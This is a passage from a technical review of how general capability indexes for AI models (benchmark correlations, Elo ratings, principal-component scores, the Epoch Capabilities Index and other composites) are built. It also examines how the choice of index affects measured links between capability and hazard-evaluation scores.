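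Exposure to test material in training may also inflate hazard scores. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra might have seen old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version of ExploitBench dated June to August 2026. If exposure inflates both the hazard score and the index, it can strengthen the measured link between them instead of weakening it.

### Swapping one benchmark for another

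To measure how similarly benchmarks rank models, Epoch AI calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of 17 benchmarks with at least five models in common. (The number of benchmarks is 15 in its description of the method and in a shorter version, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*.) The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found positive correlations for all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

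A correlation of 0.73 is high, but it leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose that hazard scores correlate at 0.9 with one benchmark, and an analyst replaces it with another that correlates at 0.73 with the first. The new correlation with hazard must lie within

0.9 × 0.73 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.73²)),

which is anywhere from 0.36 to 0.95. Choosing a replacement from the same category, at 0.79, narrows the range only to between 0.44 and 0.98.

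The matrix also gives a rough estimate of reliability to use in the attenuation formula. If two benchmarks share only general capability and measure it equally well, their correlation equals the reliability of each as a measure of it. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.73 and the hazard test's is 0.9, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.73.

This is probably optimistic for frontier models. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The order changes much more easily among models of similar age. For example, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf but scores half as high on DAYJOB, even though Surge AI created both tests and both involve professional documents.

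Some of this disagreement is systematic. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found signs of a second, smaller dimension along which models differ. Models at one end do well at agentic tasks with many steps but poorly at vision and mathematics. A mathematics test used as the index would rank these models too low, and their results on a hacking exercise might then look alarmingly high for their ability. A narrow index can also strengthen the measured link if it shares subjects with the hazard test, as MMLU does with WMDP.

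### Elo ratings

The standard Elo formula converts the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer model A about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. Only the difference between ratings has meaning, and Pimpale and colleagues stress that ratings are comparable only within the pool of models that produced them. Combining ratings from different years can therefore distort a correlation. A single snapshot avoids this problem, because adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the correlation. Adding new models to the pool can also change the gaps between existing ones, since a model may do well against some opponents and badly against others.

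Artificial Analysis uses Elo for some of its own tests, with AI judges instead of the public. To keep the scale from drifting, it fixes one reference model at 1,000 points on its office-work test and freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to its index.

Public votes depend on what voters ask and what they like. A friendly tone or a neat layout may win votes, and few voters can check a specialist answer. These preferences have little to do with a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so in a hazard study they act much like noise.

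Elo ratings have no maximum, whereas a model cannot score above 100% on GPQA Diamond. But a more capable model gains little if voters don't notice the difference, as when both answers to an easy question are good. Equal gains in rating are also not necessarily equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a model whose chance of outscoring a rival rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These steps are equal on the Elo scale, but they do not show that the model's mathematical ability increased by the same amount each time.

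Elo predicts benchmark scores fairly well. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for 38 models, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points using PC-1, 8.0 using Elo, 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date. Elo and PC-1 agreed with an R² of 0.74. If PC-1 is a fair measure of general capability, Elo is about as reliable as the typical benchmark in Epoch AI's matrix. This much noise cannot explain a very weak link between a safety test and capability. With a reliability of 0.74 for Elo and 0.9 for the safety test, correcting *PropensityBench*'s correlation of 0.10 for noise would raise it only to 0.12.

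## Principal-component scores built from many benchmarks

Any single test is noisy and favors some kinds of model over others. Combining many tests cancels some of the noise and bias, but each test needs a weight. Principal component analysis (PCA) derives the weights from the scores themselves, giving more weight to tests that correlate with the rest of the set. The weighted sum is the first principal component (PC-1).

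### From a table of scores to an index

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and then takes three steps.

1. Standardize each column. From every score, subtract the column's average, then divide by the column's standard deviation. A result of +1 means one standard deviation better than the average model in the table.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, choose the set for which the weighted sum of standardized scores varies most from model to model. These weights are the loadings.
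3. Project each model onto that direction by calculating its weighted sum. The result is the model's PC-1 score.

The loadings are the first eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix. Its eigenvalue, divided by the number of benchmarks, is the share of the total variation that PC-1 accounts for. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

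Here are five more invented models. The first PC-1 column uses only the knowledge, mathematics and first coding tests, and the second column uses all four tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | PC-1, three tests | PC-1, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | −2.44 | −2.49 |
| G | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 | −0.81 | −1.43 |
| H | 50 | 40 | 60 | 60 | −0.05 | +0.39 |
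| J | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | +1.59 | +2.12 |
| K | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | +1.71 | +1.41 |

With three tests, the loadings are 0.63 for knowledge, 0.58 for mathematics and 0.52 for coding, and PC-1 accounts for 80% of the variation. Model K has standardized scores of 1.41, 1.41 and 0, so its PC-1 score is 0.63 × 1.41 + 0.58 × 1.41 = 1.71, which puts it first.

The second coding test ranks the models in almost the same order as the first. Adding it changes the loadings to 0.54, 0.45, 0.53 and 0.48. Coding now has 50% of the total weight, up from 30%, and model J overtakes model K even though neither model has changed.

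Adding a fourth test to the index also changes its correlation with hazard scores. Suppose a hacking test gives the five models the same scores as the first coding test. Its correlation with PC-1 rises from 0.80 with three tests in the index to 0.91 with four. For a biology test with the same scores as the knowledge test, the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.93. The choice of benchmarks therefore partly determines which hazards appear closely linked to general capability.

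### Observational scaling laws

The use of PC-1 as a capability index for language models comes largely from Ruan and colleagues. They wanted to predict how performance improves with scale without having to train models at many sizes. Public models were plentiful, but compute could not put them on one scale because developers differ in how efficiently they use it. BLOOM, for example, used about 330 times as much training compute as Microsoft's phi-1.5, yet scored 31% on MMLU to phi-1.5's 44%. (The compute figure for phi-1.5 leaves out what it took to generate its synthetic training text.)

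Their 77 models came from 21 families and were all base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The eight benchmarks, none of which was a hazard test, were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K (mathematics word problems), HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and XWinograd (a multilingual test).

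PC-1 was a weighted average of all eight. The second component emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation. Within a family, PC-1 rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

PC-1 ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν,

where each family has its own θ and ν. The fit had an R² above 0.9. In a hazard study limited to one such family, then, swapping compute for PC-1 should change the correlation very little. The choice matters when a sample mixes families, as most do.

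Ruan and colleagues did not rely on PC-1 alone for their predictions. They used all three components:

predicted score = h × σ(β₁PC-1 + β₂PC-2 + β₃PC-3 + α),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, h sets its ceiling, and the fit determines the β's and α. In one set of tests they fitted the formula to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Three components gave the most consistent predictions across their tasks. When they predicted how well models work as agents, HumanEval had a large weight on both of the agent benchmarks they tried. That matters for hazard research, because a hacking exercise is also an agent task that involves programming. An analyst who keeps only PC-1 discards some of the information that would help to predict the hazard score, and may conclude that the hazard is less predictable from ordinary benchmarks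 than it is.

They also departed from the standard procedure by subtracting each benchmark's average without dividing by the standard deviation, reasoning that most of the scores already ran from 0 to 1. This gives more influence to benchmarks on which models differ widely, so "PC-1" can mean something slightly different here than in a study that standardizes its scores. In their data, MMLU scores run from about 24% to 79% and TruthfulQA scores only from about 32% to 60%, so TruthfulQA counts for less than it would after standardization.

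Pimpale and colleagues later used only the first component (PC-1), which rose nearly linearly with both compute and release date among frontier models. Of the six forecasting approaches they tried, predicting PC-1 from release date and then benchmark scores from PC-1 gave the smallest errors. For their Cybench forecasts, however, they switched to Elo because nearly all public frontier models had an Elo rating, but many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

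### Epoch AI's two components

A table of benchmark scores for current models has a much larger share of missing entries than the one Ruan and colleagues used. Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI started from the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, he used the best. He converted percentage scores to logits before filling the gaps. For each missing score, he found the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averaged their scores on the benchmark in question, giving more weight to the more similar models.

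The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. The largest were these:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot (coding) | 0.29 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 0.28 |
| LiveBench, SimpleBench, Balrog | 0.27 each |
| WeirdML | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.25 |
| CadEval | 0.24 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 0.23 |
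| GSO-Bench | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.19 |

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each square is that benchmark's share of the total. These twelve benchmarks make up about 80% of the total, and none makes up more than 9%.

Burnham then compared each component with those found in random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. Only the first was clearly larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component's largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), which all involve agentic work. Its largest negative weights were on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). A colleague recognized the pattern as Claude. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all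 Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

The second component, jokingly named Claudiness, could matter in a hazard study. PC-1 is uncorrelated with it by construction, so PC-1 cannot account for differences in hazard scores that come from agentic skill. For that reason alone, a Claude model may score higher on a long hacking exercise than PC-1 predicts. This explanation is tentative because the component is borderline, but it is easy to check by adding the component to the regression.

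### Would a plain average do?

A reader of *Safetywashing*, which also uses PC-1, asked online why the paper did not average the benchmarks instead. One of its authors replied that PCA is a more principled way to choose the weights because it gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models better, but suspected that averages would have given very similar results.

The published loadings suggest that PC-1 is almost exactly the average of the standardized scores. Krakauer ran a PCA on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, and all five loadings fell between 0.44 and 0.46. Equal weights would be 0.447 each. In the invented example, the plain average of the first three tests correlates with PC-1 at more than 0.999, and both rank the models in the same order, except that J and K tie on the average.

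PCA and a plain average give different results when one benchmark correlates weakly with the others, because PCA gives that benchmark little weight while the average counts it equally. Neither method corrects for a set of tests that overrepresents one skill. When two of the four tests measure coding, a plain average also gives coding half the weight and ranks model J first.

### Scores relative to a sample

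A PC-1 score is meaningful only relative to the table that produced it. A score of zero is the average for the models in that table, and the size of one unit depends on how much those models vary. Scores from two studies are therefore not comparable, and adding models to a table can change the loadings as well as the zero point.

Krakauer measured this second effect by adding models in order of release and calculating how far the list of loadings rotated, meaning the angle between the old list and the new one. With four benchmarks, the loadings never rotated by more than about 0.6 degrees, but with GPQA Diamond as a fifth, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated them by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer sees this as a sign that newer models differ along a dimension the other four benchmarks don't measure. The rotation is still small, since two lists of loadings 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99.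 Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks. A change in the set of benchmarks, as in the invented example, is usually a bigger concern.

As a benchmark saturates, it gradually loses weight in PC-1 without anyone removing it. If the analyst doesn't standardize, a benchmark on which every model scores about 95% adds almost no variation, so it barely affects PC-1. If the analyst does standardize, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the remaining noise. That noise correlates poorly with the other benchmarks, which lowers the loading, though not to zero. Pimpale and colleagues point out that PC-1 itself saturates if all the benchmarks do.

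Including older and weaker models in the table can hide this problem. MMLU still separates those models from the rest, so it keeps a high loading, and PC-1 fits the whole sample well even though it ranks the strongest models poorly.

### Filling the gaps

PCA needs a complete table of scores, which almost no study has. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores. They filled each gap with the benchmark's average, then repeatedly ran the PCA and replaced the filled values with those PC-1 implied, until the values converged.

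Far more scores are missing for frontier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23.3% of the cells filled. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them. Their best method described each model with two numbers and had a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but leading models' scores often differ by less. The scores also came from both developers and outside testers, and a change in testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points.

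Filling in missing scores can also make the data look more one-dimensional than they are. An estimated score agrees with the model's other scores because the analyst calculated it from them (or from the scores of similar models). If the model is unusually weak on the missing test, the estimate won't show it. This hardly matters when 1% of the table is missing, but when three-quarters is missing, much of the apparent agreement between benchmarks could come from the filling method.

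The alternative is to use only models that have a score on every benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu used. PC-1 accounted for 79.4% of the variation in those 96 configurations' scores. Because no missing scores were filled in, this is one of the better pieces of evidence that a dominant component is real. However, the 96 configurations are those that someone chose to test thoroughly, and several can be versions of the same model.

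### How large the first component is

PC-1 has a similar share in several quite different collections.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation in PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Burnham, for Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 on | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, PC-1's share is

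(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

When r is 0.5, the share is 67% for three tests but 54% for twelve, even though the tests agree equally well. Three unrelated tests would still give 33%. Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, close to the actual figure. Burnham's lower share may reflect a more varied set of tests, a shorter range of benchmark dates or the filled gaps, and he did not try to separate these explanations.

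PCA also treats all variation as if it came from ability. If a benchmark requires an odd answer format that some models handle badly, the resulting errors go into the component scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for factor analysis instead, which gives each test its own error term:

score on a test = loading × ability + error specific to that test.

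Kearns compared PCA with a version of factor analysis that let model size influence the abilities, using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks. When he held out one task at a time and predicted the strongest models' results on it, the factor version had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for PCA. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The case against PCA therefore rests more on principle than on results so far. Factor analysis also tends to find a dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

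### One ability or many skills

A dominant first component has two possible explanations, which Burnham calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the contingent case, models have many separate skills that each take their own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these skills and developers pay to improve each one.

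Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one general ability or many skills that need separate work, because separate skills can still be correlated across models if the same companies improve them at the same time. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out as a baseline a more extreme version of the many-skills view, in which each benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are uncorrelated. Zhu's data rule out this version, since all pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated.

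If a single ability underlies scores across benchmarks, and hacking or weapons-relevant biology draws on it, then the link between hazard scores and general capability should last, and a forecast based on general progress should hold for the next model. In that case, any good capability index will predict the hazard scores, and most of the disagreement between indexes is measurement error.

If the contingent explanation is right, hacking scores rise with PC-1 because companies invest heavily in coding and agents, and the correlation could weaken if one company specialized or another filtered its data. The choice of index would then matter a good deal, because each index measures a different mix of skills.

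Release date explains part of the variation that benchmarks share, but not all of it. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. A hazard score that followed release date exactly, and had no other connection with capability, would therefore correlate with that factor at about 0.71. In a three-factor analysis, removing the time trend from all the benchmarks lowered the leading factor's share of their common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. Krakauer made a similar correction, which lowered PC-1's share from 90% to 77% and left all ten pairs of tests positively correlated. So among models from the same period, those that do better on one benchmark still tend to do better on the others.

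Model size explains some of the rest, at least among open models. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between his 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for parameter count. He suspects that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Even if he is right, larger models could score higher because they have more of a single ability or because they have more room for many skills.

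After PC-1 was removed from Krakauer's data, 7 of the 10 correlations between what remained of the five test scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this pattern as specialization beneath the general factor, but it is mostly a result of arithmetic. PC-1 was nearly the average of the five tests, so each model's remainders must nearly cancel out, which with five tests is enough to produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations are better evidence of separate skills. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests one skill for difficult reasoning and another for routine step-by-step work.

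Other studies also find more than one dimension, but the number varies. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that separate patterns for different skills described improvement with scale better than one overall law. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found a few skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the count depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu's own data contained only one factor under the rule chosen in advance.

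Zhu therefore added a test of prediction, hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted scores better than a single general factor, both on the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work and on the other eight. On those four, squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single factor therefore captures most of the information that general benchmarks provide about a new test, and a few more factors add a little.

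Burnham suggests a sharper experiment, which is to test whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlates with PC-1. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Hazard tests may not be unusual enough. Few customers ask for help with weapons, but questions about dangerous biology are close to ordinary biology, and hacking exercises are close to the coding work that developers pursue hardest, so a strong correlation would fit either explanation. The success of filtering and unlearning is better evidence, because neither could selectively remove hazardous knowledge if a single ability determined every score. The strict one-ability view is therefore wrong at least for hazardous knowledge, though it is more plausible for hazards that depend on reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, where there may be no separate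 body of facts to remove.

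## The Epoch Capabilities Index and other composites

Unlike PC-1, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be calculated from an incomplete table of scores. Its method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

### The equation

The index rests on one formula:

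expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model has a capability, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. A test whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a short stretch of the scale.

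Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

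The last row follows from the formula. The logits of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and +1.39, which are 2.77 apart. Dividing 2.77 by each benchmark's slope gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

A benchmark's slope also affects how much it contributes to a model's ECI. For a model near 145, an ARC-AGI score is about seven times as informative about capability as a WeirdML score, if the two tests are equally noisy. For a model at 174, the formula predicts 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, and WeirdML is then about five times as informative. The ECI therefore in effect weights benchmarks differently at each level of capability, whereas PC-1 gives a benchmark the same weight for every model. Largely different tests can determine the scores of two models 30 points apart, so a hazard study that covers a wide range of models in effect uses a somewhat different index at each end of the range.

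### Comparing models that share no test

Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model L takes only X, model N takes only Y, and each scores 50%, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of its test. Model M takes both and scores 88% on X and 27% on Y. Dividing the logits of those scores, about 2 and −1, by the slope puts M 20 points above X and 10 points below Y. Y is therefore 30 points harder than X, and N is 30 points more capable than L.

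The comparison depends on model M's scores being reliable. If M scores 12% on Y because it mishandles the answer format, Y will seem 40 points harder than X, and N will gain 10 points even though its own test results haven't changed. With many models in M's position, one odd result has little effect.

A few models illustrate the index's range, from weak to strong. The values come from a 2025 version of Epoch AI's data, which covers 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

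| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 links GSM8K, the easiest of these three mathematics tests, to OTIS Mock AIME, the next easiest, but only weakly. Only five models in that data had scores on both tests, and they all scored 82–92% on GSM8K and 1–7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Scores so near the maximum and minimum are weak evidence of how much the tests differ in difficulty. The measured gap between old and new models must therefore depend mostly on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

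Models with similar ECIs can perform very differently on individual benchmarks. In the same data, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model built for programming, has almost the same ECI as Llama 2-70B but scores 89% on GSM8K, compared with 70% for Llama. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. If that field is closely related to a hazard, the model will have a large positive residual.

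### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the first version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the work, and some of its researchers took part. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

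The scores alone can't fix the scale, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same amount, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes. They estimated these by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points. Predictions were better for benchmarks with more scores, with an average R² of 0.71 for those with more than 25 and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

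The error bars showed how far one model's estimated capability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse. This is a reasonable sensitivity check, but it doesn't give the probability that one model is better than another.

In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian fit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty estimates as better justified. The equation is the same, but the fit produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the benchmark scores, instead of one best value for each unknown. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit does not use release date, developer or training compute, so any relation between the ECI and those quantities comes from the scores.

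The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. For a benchmark with noise s and a model with expected score p,

standard deviation of the actual score = 2s√(p(1 − p)).

This equals s at an expected score of 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Least squares gave a miss of 5 percentage points the same weight at every expected score. In the Bayesian fit, such a miss is about three times as surprising at 97% as at 50%, and a benchmark with erratic results gets less weight.

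The rule for including a model has also become stricter. Epoch AI converts scores to a common scale from 0 to 1, and at least four of a model's scores must now fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores outside that range don't count toward the four, but they are still used if the model qualifies. The rule is needed because a model that scores 99% on everything gives little indication of how far its ability exceeds the difficulty of the tests.

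Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. This doesn't change a hazard study's correlations, but it does affect the uncertainty intervals, because the two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Judging by the two anchors, one unit on Ho and colleagues' original scale equals about 24 ECI points, so their trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

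### Frontier values in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. In the October *Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, tied at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

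Astra's score was 166 in September and has since risen. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if its benchmark scores don't. The Bayesian method changed scores by only about 1 point on average among models stronger than GPT-4, so new benchmark results probably account for most of Astra's rise. A hazard study should take all its ECI values from one data release and give the release date.

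The new method can also compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 was still near its October score, the 99% corresponds to a lead of only about 3 points for Astra.

The intervals that Epoch AI published before the change overlapped almost entirely, running from 152 to 163 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 153 to 164 for Claude Opus 4.7. Such overlap is a poor guide to whether a ranking is secure, because frontier models share much of the uncertainty in their scores. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than the fit suggests, all the models that do well on them should move up together, and their order will hardly change.

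The 99% also takes for granted that one number is enough to describe a model. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering (and a Cyber ECI for hacking skill). A mathematics ECI of 170 means that a model does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these September values:

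| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index but lower on the software index. If the two scored equally on a hacking test, Fable 5.1 would look slightly more hazardous than expected when judged by the general index, while Astra would when judged by the software index.

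A high ECI also doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Robustness tests

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on which benchmarks they used. They refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and calculated the yearly rise in capability. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the values lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark also changed little. Including models with fewer benchmark scores gave similar results overall but more outliers.

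The period covered made more difference. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the trend from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, although Ho and colleagues consider the early data much less reliable.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train for the benchmarks they advertise. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever reported a score on it. They estimated every model's capability from nine such benchmarks created since 2024, and again from ten others from the same period. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, equal to about 3 ECI points or a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor).

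A gap of 3 points wouldn't distort a hazard study if it were the same for every model. But some developers may train for benchmarks more than others, and an average over all models would hide that difference. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If they do, open models will look too safe in a sample that also includes closed ones.

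The index also depends on how benchmark designers group their questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because results on individual questions are often unavailable, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as a single score. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would get double the weight in the fit. A second coding test revealed the same weakness in PC-1. A subject covered by many small tests therefore has more influence than one covered by a single large test. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own set of benchmarks leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

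### Why a stable trend can hide unstable rankings

The yearly trend is an average over many models, so errors in their positions mostly cancel. If each refit moved every model up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the trend through twelve frontier models released at even intervals over two and a half years would vary by only about 0.04 units a year. But two models whose true capabilities differ by 0.05 units would appear in the wrong order in more than a third of the refits. Differences that small are normal at the frontier. When Ho and colleagues published their results, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another.

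A correlation with hazard scores depends on each model's own position on the index, so it can be unstable even when the overall trend is stable. In a sample of ten current frontier models, the correlation could change substantially if a few neighboring models swapped places.

Random deletion is also a lenient test. Every subset comes from the same pool, so if mathematics dominates the pool, it will dominate most of the subsets. The refits show what happens when an analyst has fewer benchmarks of the same kinds, but not what would happen if someone with different interests had chosen the benchmarks.

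### Artificial Analysis and Anthropic

Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index by choosing tests, weighting them, and combining the results, without estimating how difficult each test is. The tests include CritPt (physics), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research carried out by an agent), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) and HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam.

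This kind of index is easy to understand, and a model's score doesn't change when other models' results do. But scores from before and after a change of tests aren't comparable. Suppose a test with 10% of the weight, on which a model scores 96%, is replaced by one on which it scores 30%. The model's index score falls by 6.6 points, though its capability hasn't changed. The ECI can include a new, harder test without such a drop, because the fit also estimates the test's difficulty.

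On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Opus 5.5 was ahead of the older GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 57, but Epoch AI considers GPT-6 Astra probably the more capable model. Both gaps are small, and either could be noise. Still, a study of current frontier models could get a different ranking, and so a different correlation with hazard, by switching from one well-known composite to the other.

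Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, mostly from benchmarks that outsiders can't see. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a fit to about 300 models, mainly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks. A model run with and without step-by-step reasoning counts as two models. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic calls its index the AECI and warns that its values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

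To test whether its models had begun to improve faster, Anthropic divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the change. Anthropic also refitted the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars were largest for Mythos Preview, the model whose hazards mattered most, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure such a strong model precisely.

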